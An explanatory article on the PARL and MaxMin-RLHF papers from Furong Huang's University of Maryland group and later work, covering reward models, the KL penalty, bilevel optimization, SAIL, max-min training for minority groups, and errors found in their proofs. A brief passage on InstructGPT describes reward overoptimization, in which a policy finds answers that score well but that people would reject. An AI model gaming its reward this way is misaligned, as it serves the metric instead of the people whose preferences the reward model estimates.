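# PARL and MaxMin-RLHF: University of Maryland research on aligning AI systems with human preferences

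## The researchers and the standard way of training on human preferences

PARL and MaxMin-RLHF are two papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems on human preferences. Furong Huang's group at the University of Maryland wrote them with partners at Princeton University, the University of Central Florida (UCF) and JP Morgan, and both appeared at machine learning conferences in 2024. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers or actions, and developers fit a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an answer or a course of action. The developers then train a second model, the *policy*, to score well on that reward. The policy gives each possible answer or action a probability.

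Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *PARL* that the usual algorithms ignore the reward model's effect on the data used to refit it. The reward model shapes the policy, which produces the behavior that people compare next. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices follows the majority and neglects minorities. They instead train for whichever group is worst off.

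### People and funding

Souradip Chakraborty is first author of both papers, though he and Jiahao Qiu of Princeton contributed equally to MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty started his doctorate at Maryland in fall 2021, and his résumé lists Huang and Dinesh Manocha, also at Maryland, as his advisers and Alec Koppel of JP Morgan as his mentor. Mengdi Wang of Princeton co-authored both papers.

Both papers list Amrit Singh Bedi at UCF, but he was a research assistant professor at Maryland before moving there, according to UCF's profile *Amrit Singh Bedi*, and worked at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory from 2019 to 2022. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Furong Huang*, lists joint work by Huang, Chakraborty, Bedi, Koppel and Manocha from 2022, at first on reinforcement learning for agents that learn a model of their surroundings. The collaboration was therefore closer than the list of four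 institutions suggests.

Much of the research funding came from the US military. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and Huang acknowledge two programs of the defense research agency DARPA, the research offices of the Navy and the Air Force, the National Science Foundation, and faculty fellowships from Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan. Manocha and Bedi had an Army cooperative agreement, and Wang had support from the National Science Foundation, the Navy and the biotechnology company Genmab. PARL lists much the same funding, plus Amazon Research Awards for Manocha and Bedi.

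Huang, an associate professor, has since moved further toward robots. In the University of Maryland's interview *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she describes her aim as trustworthy agents, both digital and physical, and says she is particularly interested in world models, meaning ways for an agent to anticipate the consequences of its actions. Her lab recently gained a physical space with robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators. In one project there, a robot moves through a building without a map. Her University of Maryland profile, *Furong Huang*, emphasizes foundation models for robotics, which are large general models that combine perception, planning and control across different machines. Bedi still works mainly on alignment. His home page, *Amrit Singh Bedi*, lists an adjunct post at Maryland from 2026 to 2029 alongside his job at UCF.

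### The three steps of RLHF

The usual way to train language models on human preferences has three steps. MaxMin-RLHF takes its description of them almost unchanged from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries. The later steps start from this fine-tuned model.

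The next step is to build a reward model. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers then fit the reward model, a function that gives the chosen answers higher numbers than the rejected ones. It is often a copy of the starting model with one layer added at the end that outputs a single number.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy begins as another copy of the starting model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need reinforcement learning because text consists of separate words, so they can't change a word slightly and measure the effect on the reward, as ordinary gradient training would require.

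Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these steps to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For the last step, they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, and penalized the policy at every token, or word fragment, for drifting from the fine-tuned model. They added this KL penalty to limit overoptimization. A reward model only estimates what people like, so a policy optimized hard enough against it can find answers that score well but that people would reject.

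### From choices to rewards

To get numbers out of choices, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand form is a logistic curve in the difference of the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, A's chance is 75%, and if it is 2.2 higher, the chance is 90%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

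Fitting the reward model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and training lowers the average loss. If the model gives the chosen answer a reward 1.1 higher than the other answer's, the loss is about 0.29; if the reward is 1.1 lower, the loss is about 1.39.

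If 100 people judge the same pair and 75 pick A, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two responses is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The result is the same whether each person would pick A three times in four, or 75 people always want A and 25 always want B. The criticism in MaxMin-RLHF starts from this fact.

### The KL penalty and the closed-form policy

The last step of RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

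expected reward − beta × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(policy(y) / start(y)) over the answers y that the policy gives, where start(y) is the probability of y under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number beta sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

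This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

policy(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues take the derivation from earlier work. If the distribution on the right-hand side is called the target, taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = beta × log(target(y) / start(y)) + beta × log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the terms with the starting model and leaves beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy, target). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the objective is highest when the policy equals the target.

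A low beta can turn a three-to-one vote between two answers into a policy that almost always gives the winning answer. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the start and the vote produces a reward difference of 1.1. The trained policy gives the better answer 75% of the time with beta at 1, which matches the vote, 90% with beta at 0.5, and more than 99.99% with beta at 0.1. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it about 8% of the time with beta at 0.5 and 99.8% with beta at 0.1. An answer that the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

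The formula describes the exact optimum, which PPO only approaches. Nobody can compute Z directly for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the formula is useful in proofs because it turns a statement about rewards into one about policies. Rafailov and colleagues also used it to build direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that fits the policy to the human choices without a separate reward model.

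### Why only reward differences count

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r(A) − r(B). Answers with rewards of 1.1 and 0 therefore lead to the same predicted choices as answers with rewards of 101.1 and 100. More generally, if the same amount is added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, it cannot be detected by comparing those answers, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. The added amount also does not change the best policy, because it multiplies every answer's factor by the same number, which cancels when dividing by Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent.

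The freedom to shift rewards is harmless in ordinary RLHF. Developers usually remove it by convention, for instance by shifting the rewards so that they average zero. It becomes awkward when two groups of people each have their own reward function. If a policy earns 2 by one group's reward and 5 by the other's, those numbers don't show which group it serves worse, because either scale can be shifted without changing any predicted choice. A rule that favors the worst-off group has to compare these levels, so it needs a further convention to fix them.

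The size of a difference in reward reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other. Someone who always picks the shorter of two answers produces a large difference even if she hardly cares about length.

### The older loop from robotics

RLHF did not begin with chatbots. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and their procedure is a loop in which three processes run side by side:

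1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from this behavior and shows them to a person, who says which clip is better.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, and the new version goes back to the policy.

The Bradley-Terry model also applies to clips. A clip's reward is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps, and the difference between two clips' rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people mostly about clips on which their predictions differed, although choosing questions this way made the results worse on some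 tasks.

The training required little human effort. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the hired judges needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the original tasks, and about an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function. In other runs, a program replaced the person and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. This makes experiments inexpensive and lets researchers measure success exactly, but it leaves out real people. Later work in robotics, including PARL, also relies on simulated judges.

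Lee and colleagues (2021) refined the loop in *PEBBLE*, the main baseline for PARL. An untrained policy moves at random, so a judge can learn very little from its first clips. PEBBLE therefore first lets the policy explore without feedback to collect varied behavior. It then alternates between learning the reward and training the policy, and relabels the stored experience with the new rewards each time the reward model changes.

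In the language-model procedure described above, people compare answers from the starting model, generated before any reward model exists. In the robotics loop, they compare clips from a policy that has already trained on the current reward. Changing the reward model therefore changes the policy, which changes the clips people judge in the next round. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. PARL objects to how the reward model is refitted, because the calculation takes the clips as given and ignores that the reward model helped produce them.

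### Dates of the main papers

- **August 2023:** The group posts PARL on 3 August; dblp records it under an earlier title, *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*. The last revision follows on 30 April 2024.
- **February 2024:** First version of MaxMin-RLHF.
- **May 2024:** PARL appears at the conference ICLR in Vienna. The group posts *Transfer Q Star*, on decoding-time alignment, which means steering a model's answers while it generates them, without retraining. Bedi lists it under the conference NeurIPS 2024.
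- **June 2024:** *SAIL*, on aligning language models with feedback collected during training.
- **July 2024:** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues publish MaxMin-RLHF in the proceedings of the conference ICML, also in Vienna.
- **2025:** *Immune*, a decoding-time defense against prompts designed to break a model's safety training, appears at the conference CVPR.
- **April 2026:** The notice for Chakraborty's doctoral defense, *PhD Defense* (2026), presents PARL and MaxMin-RLHF as the half of his thesis that deals with training, and the decoding-time work as the other half.

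## PARL and the work that followed from it, 2023 to 2026

PARL turns the robotics loop into a single bilevel optimization problem, where the goal is to find the best reward parameters under the constraint that the policy is optimal for them.

### The two levels

The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning. It takes a reward function with parameters v and finds the policy with the highest expected total reward. The upper level lets that policy act, scores its behavior and looks for the v with the highest average score:

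maximize over v: G(v) = average of U(behavior, v), where the behavior comes from the best policy for v.

In RLHF, the behavior is a pair of clips, and U is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to a person's choice between them under the Bradley-Terry formula. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that other design problems have the same form. An engineer might choose where to put a workbench so that a robot arm trained to reach it uses little energy. A government might set tax rates knowing that households will then change how much they work and buy.

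### The missing gradient term

To improve v, one needs the gradient of G. The parameters v enter G twice, once in the score U and once through the policy that produces the behavior. Written out, G is a sum over all possible behaviors of U times the probability of that behavior, so the product rule gives two terms:

gradient of G = average of [gradient of U] + average of [U × sum over steps of the gradient of log policy(action)].

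All gradients are with respect to v. The logarithm in the second term comes from the identity that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of a course of behavior also depends on how the environment responds, but v does not affect that part, so only the policy's choices contribute to the gradient. The usual methods compute only the first term.

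A one-step example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose the policy picks between two actions, choosing action 1 with probability sigmoid(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). Action 1 is worth 1 and the other action is worth 0, so G(v) = sigmoid(v). The first term is zero because neither value depends on v. At v = 0, the second term is action 1's probability (0.5) times its value (1) times the derivative of its log-probability (0.5), which gives 0.25, the true slope of G. A learner that treats its data as fixed computes a gradient of 0 and does not change v.

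### Implicit differentiation and the A-PARL algorithm

The second term is hard to compute because the best policy is the result of a whole training run. PARL gets its derivative indirectly. Let theta be the policy's parameters and J(v, theta) the lower-level objective. At the best theta, the derivative of J with respect to theta is zero, and it has to stay zero as v changes. Differentiating this condition with respect to v gives

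change in best theta per change in v = −(mixed second derivative of J) × (second derivative of J in theta)⁻¹.

The sigmoid policy above comes from a choice between two actions, with rewards v and 0, where the KL penalty has beta = 1 and the starting model picks each action half the time. If the policy picks action 1, which has reward v, with probability sigmoid(theta), the derivative of J with respect to theta is sigmoid(theta) × (1 − sigmoid(theta)) × (v − theta), which is zero at theta = v. At v = 0, the mixed derivative is 0.25 and the second derivative in theta is −0.25. The negative of their ratio is 1, so the best theta changes by the same amount as v.

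With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and the formula uses its inverse. For the walking task, Chakraborty and colleagues used networks with 1,024 units per layer. About a million weights connect two such layers, and the Hessian for those weights alone would have about a trillion entries.

A-PARL, the algorithm in PARL, repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy with K steps of ordinary policy-gradient training.
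2. Treat the resulting policy as if it were the best one, and compute both gradient terms from its behavior.
3. Move the reward parameters one step along that gradient.

In the experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues also used first-order approximations, which avoid some of the second-derivative calculations. Five of the seven PARL authors later worked on *SAIL*, a version for language models, in which Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) warn that such approximations "can be arbitrarily bad".

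### The robot experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues report results on three simulated tasks. In Walker, a two-legged figure has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm opens a door or presses a button whose position varies. The judges were programs that compared clips by the true reward, with some randomness, shortsightedness and mistakes added to make them judge more like people. The baselines were PEBBLE and PEBBLE with SURF, an extension that also learns from altered clips and clips without human labels. A policy trained directly on the true reward served as an upper reference.

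On average over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to the reference policy's performance sooner than either baseline did. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task, but they do not name the task or the score that counts as solving it. After 500,000 steps in the environment, the A-PARL policy opened the door, while the PEBBLE policy got stuck.

The comparison with PEBBLE is more informative than the one with SURF because A-PARL and PEBBLE used the same learning rate, optimizer and other settings. Chakraborty and colleagues limited how much altered and automatically labeled data SURF used, and they say more of it could improve SURF significantly. Their appendix describes a fourth task, a running cheetah, that the main comparison leaves out. They did not test any language models. Because the code relied on approximations, the gains are stronger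 evidence for A-PARL as a practical method than for the exact gradient.

### The O(1/T) guarantee

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the squared length of the upper gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most a constant divided by T. A-PARL therefore needs on the order of 1/epsilon rounds to bring that average below a small number epsilon. A small gradient means that small changes to v no longer help much, but v may still not be the best reward.

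PARL calls its result a bound on sample complexity, but T is the number of reward updates. The proof assumes exact gradients, so it does not bound the number of trajectories needed to estimate them. It also lets the number of policy steps grow by one each round, for a total of about 500,000 over 1,000 rounds. This growth only makes the proof easier, and later analyses need far fewer steps.

The conditions on the lower level are harder to accept. The best policy has to be unique, and the Hessian must have no eigenvalues near zero, because otherwise its inverse becomes extremely large. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that softmax policies, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, satisfy this under a common assumption about their features. But their formula for the Hessian lacks a term, the product of the gradient of the log probability with itself. In the earlier example of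 two actions, with rewards 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, their formula gives −0.125 at theta = 0, but the true second derivative is 0, which has no inverse. The example also has no finite best theta, because raising theta always raises the expected reward.

Adding a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness gives this example a finite optimum. The theorem's objective has no such bonus, but the robot experiments included one because they used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions.

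### Is prediction the right target?

For the workbench, U measures energy use, which the engineer wants to reduce, so the missing term clearly belongs in the calculation. In RLHF, U measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices. U can rise because the reward model improves or because the policy starts to produce comparisons that are easier to predict.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time. The correct reward difference is then 2.2. If beta is 1 and both answers start with equal probability, the matching policy gives A 90% of the time. Ordinary fitting finds the correct reward difference from any large set of comparisons that includes A against B.

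The bilevel objective reaches its maximum at a different reward model and policy. If a policy gives A 90% of the time and writes both answers in each comparison, only 18% of the pairs set A against B. The rest compare an answer with itself, and no model can predict those choices better than chance. The average log probability of the choices is −0.627. It rises to −0.582 if the reward difference drops to about 1.1 and the policy gives A only 75% of the time. This makes the reward model wrong and the policy worse, but the objective increases because more of the comparisons are predictable. Real answers seldom repeat word for word, but the same problem arises when a policy's answers are all about equally good.

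If the reward model can represent people's preferences, PARL's added term can pull it away from them. PARL is easier to justify when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere and has to be accurate in the situations the policy reaches. Even then, ordinary refitting on fresh clips already provides some of that accuracy. In the robot experiments the true reward rose, so the pull toward easy comparisons can't have dominated there.

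### SAIL: one level for language models

Inverting a Hessian is hopeless for a model with billions of parameters. In June 2024, Ding and colleagues avoided it by including a KL penalty in the lower level and using the closed-form policy to express reward differences through the policy itself. The reward model disappears, and the two levels become one:

maximize the average of F = log sigmoid(beta × [log(policy(w) / start(w)) − log(policy(l) / start(l))]).

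Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. DPO uses the same formula with answers from a fixed dataset. In SAIL the current policy generates the answers, so the gradient has DPO's usual term plus a new one, the average of F × (gradient of log policy(w) + gradient of log policy(l)). Ding and colleagues note that the new term favors pairs of answers that are as different as possible, which they consider efficient exploration. In the example with answers A and B, which is an exact instance of their objective, the same term moves the policy from 90% to 75%. They also say that their procedure converges to the ground truth, but it does not in this example.

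Fresh answers need fresh labels. Ding and colleagues tested three ways of supplying them, always mixed with the original data:

- **DDP** keeps the answers in the dataset and lets the policy relabel them, using the preferences its own probabilities imply.
- **DPP** lets the policy both write and label new answers.
- **DPR** lets the policy write new answers and a separate reward model label them.

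On a model with half a billion parameters, the best settings raised the win rate above DPO's by 3.9% for DDP, 11.6% for DPP and 11.4% for DPR. Training took 12%, 86% and 189% longer, respectively. GPT-4 judged each answer against the preferred one in the dataset. Ding and colleagues then trained two larger models, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion. They also scored these on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of ten.

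| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

DPP is the only variant that beats DPO in every column. DDP has a lower win rate than DPO on Llama-3, although Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants outperform DPO.

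These results don't establish that the new gradient term is responsible. DPP and DPR add both fresh answers and the new term, while the main baseline, DPO, has neither. Ding and colleagues excluded PPO and iterative DPO, which also trains on fresh answers, from their main baselines because of the resources both methods require. Their best settings gave the new term a weight of only 0.2 or 0.3. For DPP, a weight above 0.4 could make training unstable.

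### From rounds to samples

Other researchers kept the two levels but tried to avoid using the Hessian. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) object that PARL's implicit gradient is not well defined in general, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters and may have several optima. They credit PARL with a strong gain in performance but describe it as needing a strongly convex lower level, which is stricter than the condition PARL states.

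Their alternative drops the demand that the policy be optimal and charges for any shortfall. In its simplest form, one minimizes

upper-level loss + lambda × (best possible expected reward − expected reward of the current policy).

This approach needs only first derivatives. To keep the shortfall below delta, lambda must be at least of order 1/delta, and the number of rounds grows with lambda. The analysis covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and its result, like PARL's theorem, is in terms of the number of rounds.

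In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh, Bedi and colleagues (2025) proved the first bound on the number of samples needed when states and actions are continuous. For finite problems, they list an earlier bound of order epsilon^-3.5. Their algorithm trains two policies. One maximizes the reward alone, while the other also gives a small weight to the upper-level loss. The algorithm approximates the term with the Hessian by taking the difference in how the reward parameters affect the two policies and dividing it by that weight. A smaller weight makes this estimate less biased but noisier, and balancing the two errors gives a bound of order epsilon^-3.

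In July 2026, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) lowered the order to epsilon^-2, so a target ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000. The method adds a bonus for randomness to the lower level, which gives the best policy a closed form even in tasks with many steps. This makes it possible to compute the missing derivative without a Hessian. For each action, the method adds up the discounted reward gradients that follow it, subtracts the average of this sum over all actions, and divides the result by the weight of the bonus. In the one-step example, with a weight of 1, this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for action 1, the same rate as before.

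Saxena and colleagues no longer need a unique best policy, and they drop a condition that Gaur and colleagues placed on a combination of the upper and lower objectives. They still assume that the lower level has no suboptimal stationary points and that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum the algorithm follows, although they never compute the Hessian. If the network can't represent the closed-form policy, more samples do not remove the resulting error. The improvement is so far theoretical, since the main text reports no experiments.

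### SAIL with unreliable labels

All these bounds assume that the choices made by people, or by the program that stands in for them, are correct. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that the feedback loop can amplify labeling errors. If judges favor long answers, the policy produces longer ones, and the judges' next comparisons are between those longer answers.

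They therefore minimize SAIL's loss in the worst case, where every preference probability may be off by up to rho. If the policy implies a reward difference of u between two answers, the losses for the two possible choices differ by exactly the size of u. Shifting the probability by rho toward the choice with the higher loss adds rho times the size of u. The robust loss is SAIL's ordinary loss plus this amount, averaged over the pairs of answers that the policy generates.

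The penalty discourages large reward differences between answers, but only if the policy gives both answers. With two answers, it vanishes when the policy treats them alike and approaches zero when the policy almost always gives the same one. Li and colleagues therefore prove only that the method approaches a stationary point, using on the order of epsilon^-2 labels. The proof covers policies with a simple log-linear form and a finite set of answers. It also applies to the original SAIL, which is the case where rho is zero.

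## MaxMin-RLHF in 2024: the theorem, the algorithm and the experiments

PARL and its successors fit one reward function to everyone's choices, as if everyone wanted the same thing. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues divide people into preference groups, each with its own reward function, and work out what a shared reward model learns when the groups disagree.

### What a shared reward model learns

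Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Let p(u) be the probability that a member of group u prefers A, and let eta(u) be the group share, the fraction of the preference data that comes from group u. In the pooled data, people prefer A with probability

p = sum over all groups u of eta(u) × p(u).

The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts this p. Suppose 80% of the data comes from people who prefer A with probability 0.9, and 20% from people who prefer it with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is 0.14 below the majority's probability and 0.56 above the minority's. The reward model therefore scores A higher, even though the minority picks B four times out of five.

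With two groups, the distance of group u from the average is 1 − eta(u) times the distance between the groups, which is 0.7 here. The minority supplies a quarter as much data as the majority, so it is four times as far from the average.

With three or more answers, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces the average. Suppose the majority prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers A to C with probability 0.99. If the minority has exactly the opposite tastes, the pooled 80/20 data give 74% for A over B, 74% for B over C and 79% for A over C. But a Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two figures must give 89% for A over C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that in such cases the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives.

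### Lemma 1 and its correction

Chakraborty and colleagues want to show that a group with unusual preferences gets a reward model far from its own. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. The list of weights is phi\* for the shared reward model and phi(u) for the model that fits group u alone. D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. Diversity(u, k) is the total variation distance between the preferences of groups u and k, which for a single pair of answers is just the difference between p(u) and p(k), ignoring the sign. Lemma 1 in the ICML version reads

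length of (phi\* − phi(u)) ≥ 1/(2D) × sum over groups k of eta(k) × Diversity(u, k).

The proof first shows, correctly, that if two models predict very different choices, their weights must be far apart, because a small change in the weights can change the predictions only a little. It then sets the distance between group u and the average of the groups equal to the average distance between u and all the groups. This is wrong because differences in opposite directions cancel, so the average distance is only an upper limit on the distance to the average.

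Three groups of equal size, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, are a counterexample to the lemma. The average is 0.5, so the shared reward model fits the middle group perfectly. But the average distance from the middle group to the three groups is about 0.27, so the lemma implies a positive mismatch for that group. With only two groups, no differences cancel, and the original lemma is correct.

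In December 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues posted a corrected version that thanks Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding the bug. The new bound is

length of (phi\* − phi(u)) ≥ epsilon × (1 − eta(u)) / (4D),

where epsilon = Diversity(u, j) − the largest Diversity(k, j) among the groups k other than u.

Here j is one of the two groups that are furthest apart. Epsilon measures how much further u is from j than any other group is, and the lemma applies only if epsilon is positive. In the 80/20 example, epsilon is 0.7 for the minority, and 0.7 × 0.8 gives the true distance of 0.56. For the middle group among the three, epsilon is negative, so the lemma does not apply.

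The repair makes the lemma much weaker when groups resemble each other. For example, four equal groups at 0.1, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.9 have an average of 0.5, and each is at least 0.38 away from it. But epsilon is at most 0.02, because every group is within 0.02 of another.

### The alignment gap

The next step goes from rewards to policies. The alignment gap of group u is

F(u, best policy for u) − F(u, shared policy),

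where F(u, policy) is the group's average reward under the policy minus the KL penalty. The proof of the corrected theorem ends with the bound

alignment gap of u ≥ lambda × epsilon × (1 − eta(u)) / (64 × L × beta² × D²).

Lambda is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. It is zero if some change to the weights leaves every reward unchanged. L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policies give to any answer.

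The correction by Yang and Zhao concerned only Lemma 1. The following objections come from a fresh check of the corrected appendices, not from a published erratum:

- The proof assumes that the averaged choices follow a Bradley-Terry model themselves. As the example with three answers shows, they often do not.
- It sets the convexity constant of the objective to 1, but the constant is beta. With beta at 0.1, this alone makes the bound ten times too high.
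- It uses the closed-form policy to turn a difference between policies into a difference between rewards, but drops the normalizing constant Z. Adding 5 to every reward then counts as a large difference, although it leaves the policy unchanged.
- It needs the square of the lemma's bound but squares only the 4D. In the 80/20 example, 0.56 should become 0.31. L should also be squared.

Fixing these steps would still not give a useful bound for a language model, because the bound shrinks with the probability of the least likely answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so that probability is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

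The qualitative conclusion survives, and it has a much shorter proof. The derivation of the closed-form policy shows that the alignment gap is exactly

beta × KL(shared policy, best policy for u).

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the same identity for language models. The gap is zero only if the two policies are equal, so when two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, leaves a gap for at least one group.

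In the 80/20 example, if beta is 1 and both answers start out equally likely, the shared policy gives A 76% of the time. The gap is 0.08 for the majority and 0.73 for the minority. Lowering beta to 0.1 reduces the majority's gap to practically zero and raises the minority's to 1.39, the full difference between its rewards for B and A.

### Training for the worst-off group

Since no single policy can suit everyone, Chakraborty and colleagues need a rule for sharing out the losses. They take the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. The max-min objective is

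maximize over policies: lowest average reward of any group − beta × KL(policy, starting model).

Usually nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. The algorithm therefore begins with expectation-maximization, a method for fitting several models to data of unknown origin:

1. Start with one reward model per group. Assign each user to the model that makes all of that user's choices together most probable.
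2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Let the policy write answers, score them with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy with PPO on that group's reward and return to step 3.

Developers have to set the number of groups in advance, and each user needs to have made several choices. If one reward model gives each of a user's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, the ten choices together are about 270 times as likely under the first model, while a single choice is less than twice as likely.

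Steps 3 and 4 do not use the group shares directly, so a group that supplies 1% of the data counts as much as one that supplies 99%, although the smaller group's reward model will be less accurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz later found in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2026) that a minority needed a share of about 20% to come near parity.

The max-min rule favors compromises. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.7 for both. If the first group has 80% of the weight, the average reward is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C, so A is the best answer by that measure. Under max-min the best answer is C, because its lowest reward is 0.7 and the lowest for A and B is 0. If C's reward were only 0.4 for both groups, the max-min policy without a KL penalty would give A and B half the time each, because each group's average reward would then be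 0.5.

A single reward function can also lead to the compromise, C. With equal weights, A and B average 0.5 and C averages 0.7. C has the highest average whenever the first group's weight is between 30% and 70%. More generally, by the minimax theorem of game theory, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the group rewards. "Impossibility" is therefore too strong a word for the problem with a single reward. Ordinary RLHF neglects minorities because it weights people by how much data they supply, and one can change those weights.

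A more serious problem is that people's choices do not determine the level of a group's rewards. If all of the second group's rewards rise by 1, A gives the groups 1 and 1, B gives 0 and 2, and C gives 0.7 and 1.7, so max-min switches from C to A. Neither part of the published algorithm sets these levels. The shift does not change the alignment gap, because it adds the same amount to both terms, so minimizing the largest gap would pick C before and after the shift.

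### Sentiment and brevity with GPT-2

The smaller of the two language-model experiments used GPT-2 and movie reviews from IMDb. Automatic rules, rather than people, determined which text was preferred in each comparison. For the majority group, which had 80% of the comparisons, it was the text that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive. For the minority group, which had the other 20%, it was the shorter text.

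After ordinary RLHF with one reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. After max-min training, its reviews were positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues report these results in charts of sentiment and length.

The two groups are easy to reconcile because the majority hardly cares about length and the minority hardly cares about sentiment. A short, positive review satisfies both, like answer C in the example. The test shows that max-min training can find such answers when ordinary RLHF misses them at the same 80/20 split, but it does not involve a real conflict. An appendix adds a similar toy navigation task, in which a delivery vehicle on a grid can find a route that serves two groups.

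### Opposed users with Tulu2-7B

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups with opposite instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other two pairs contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the users by following these instructions. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

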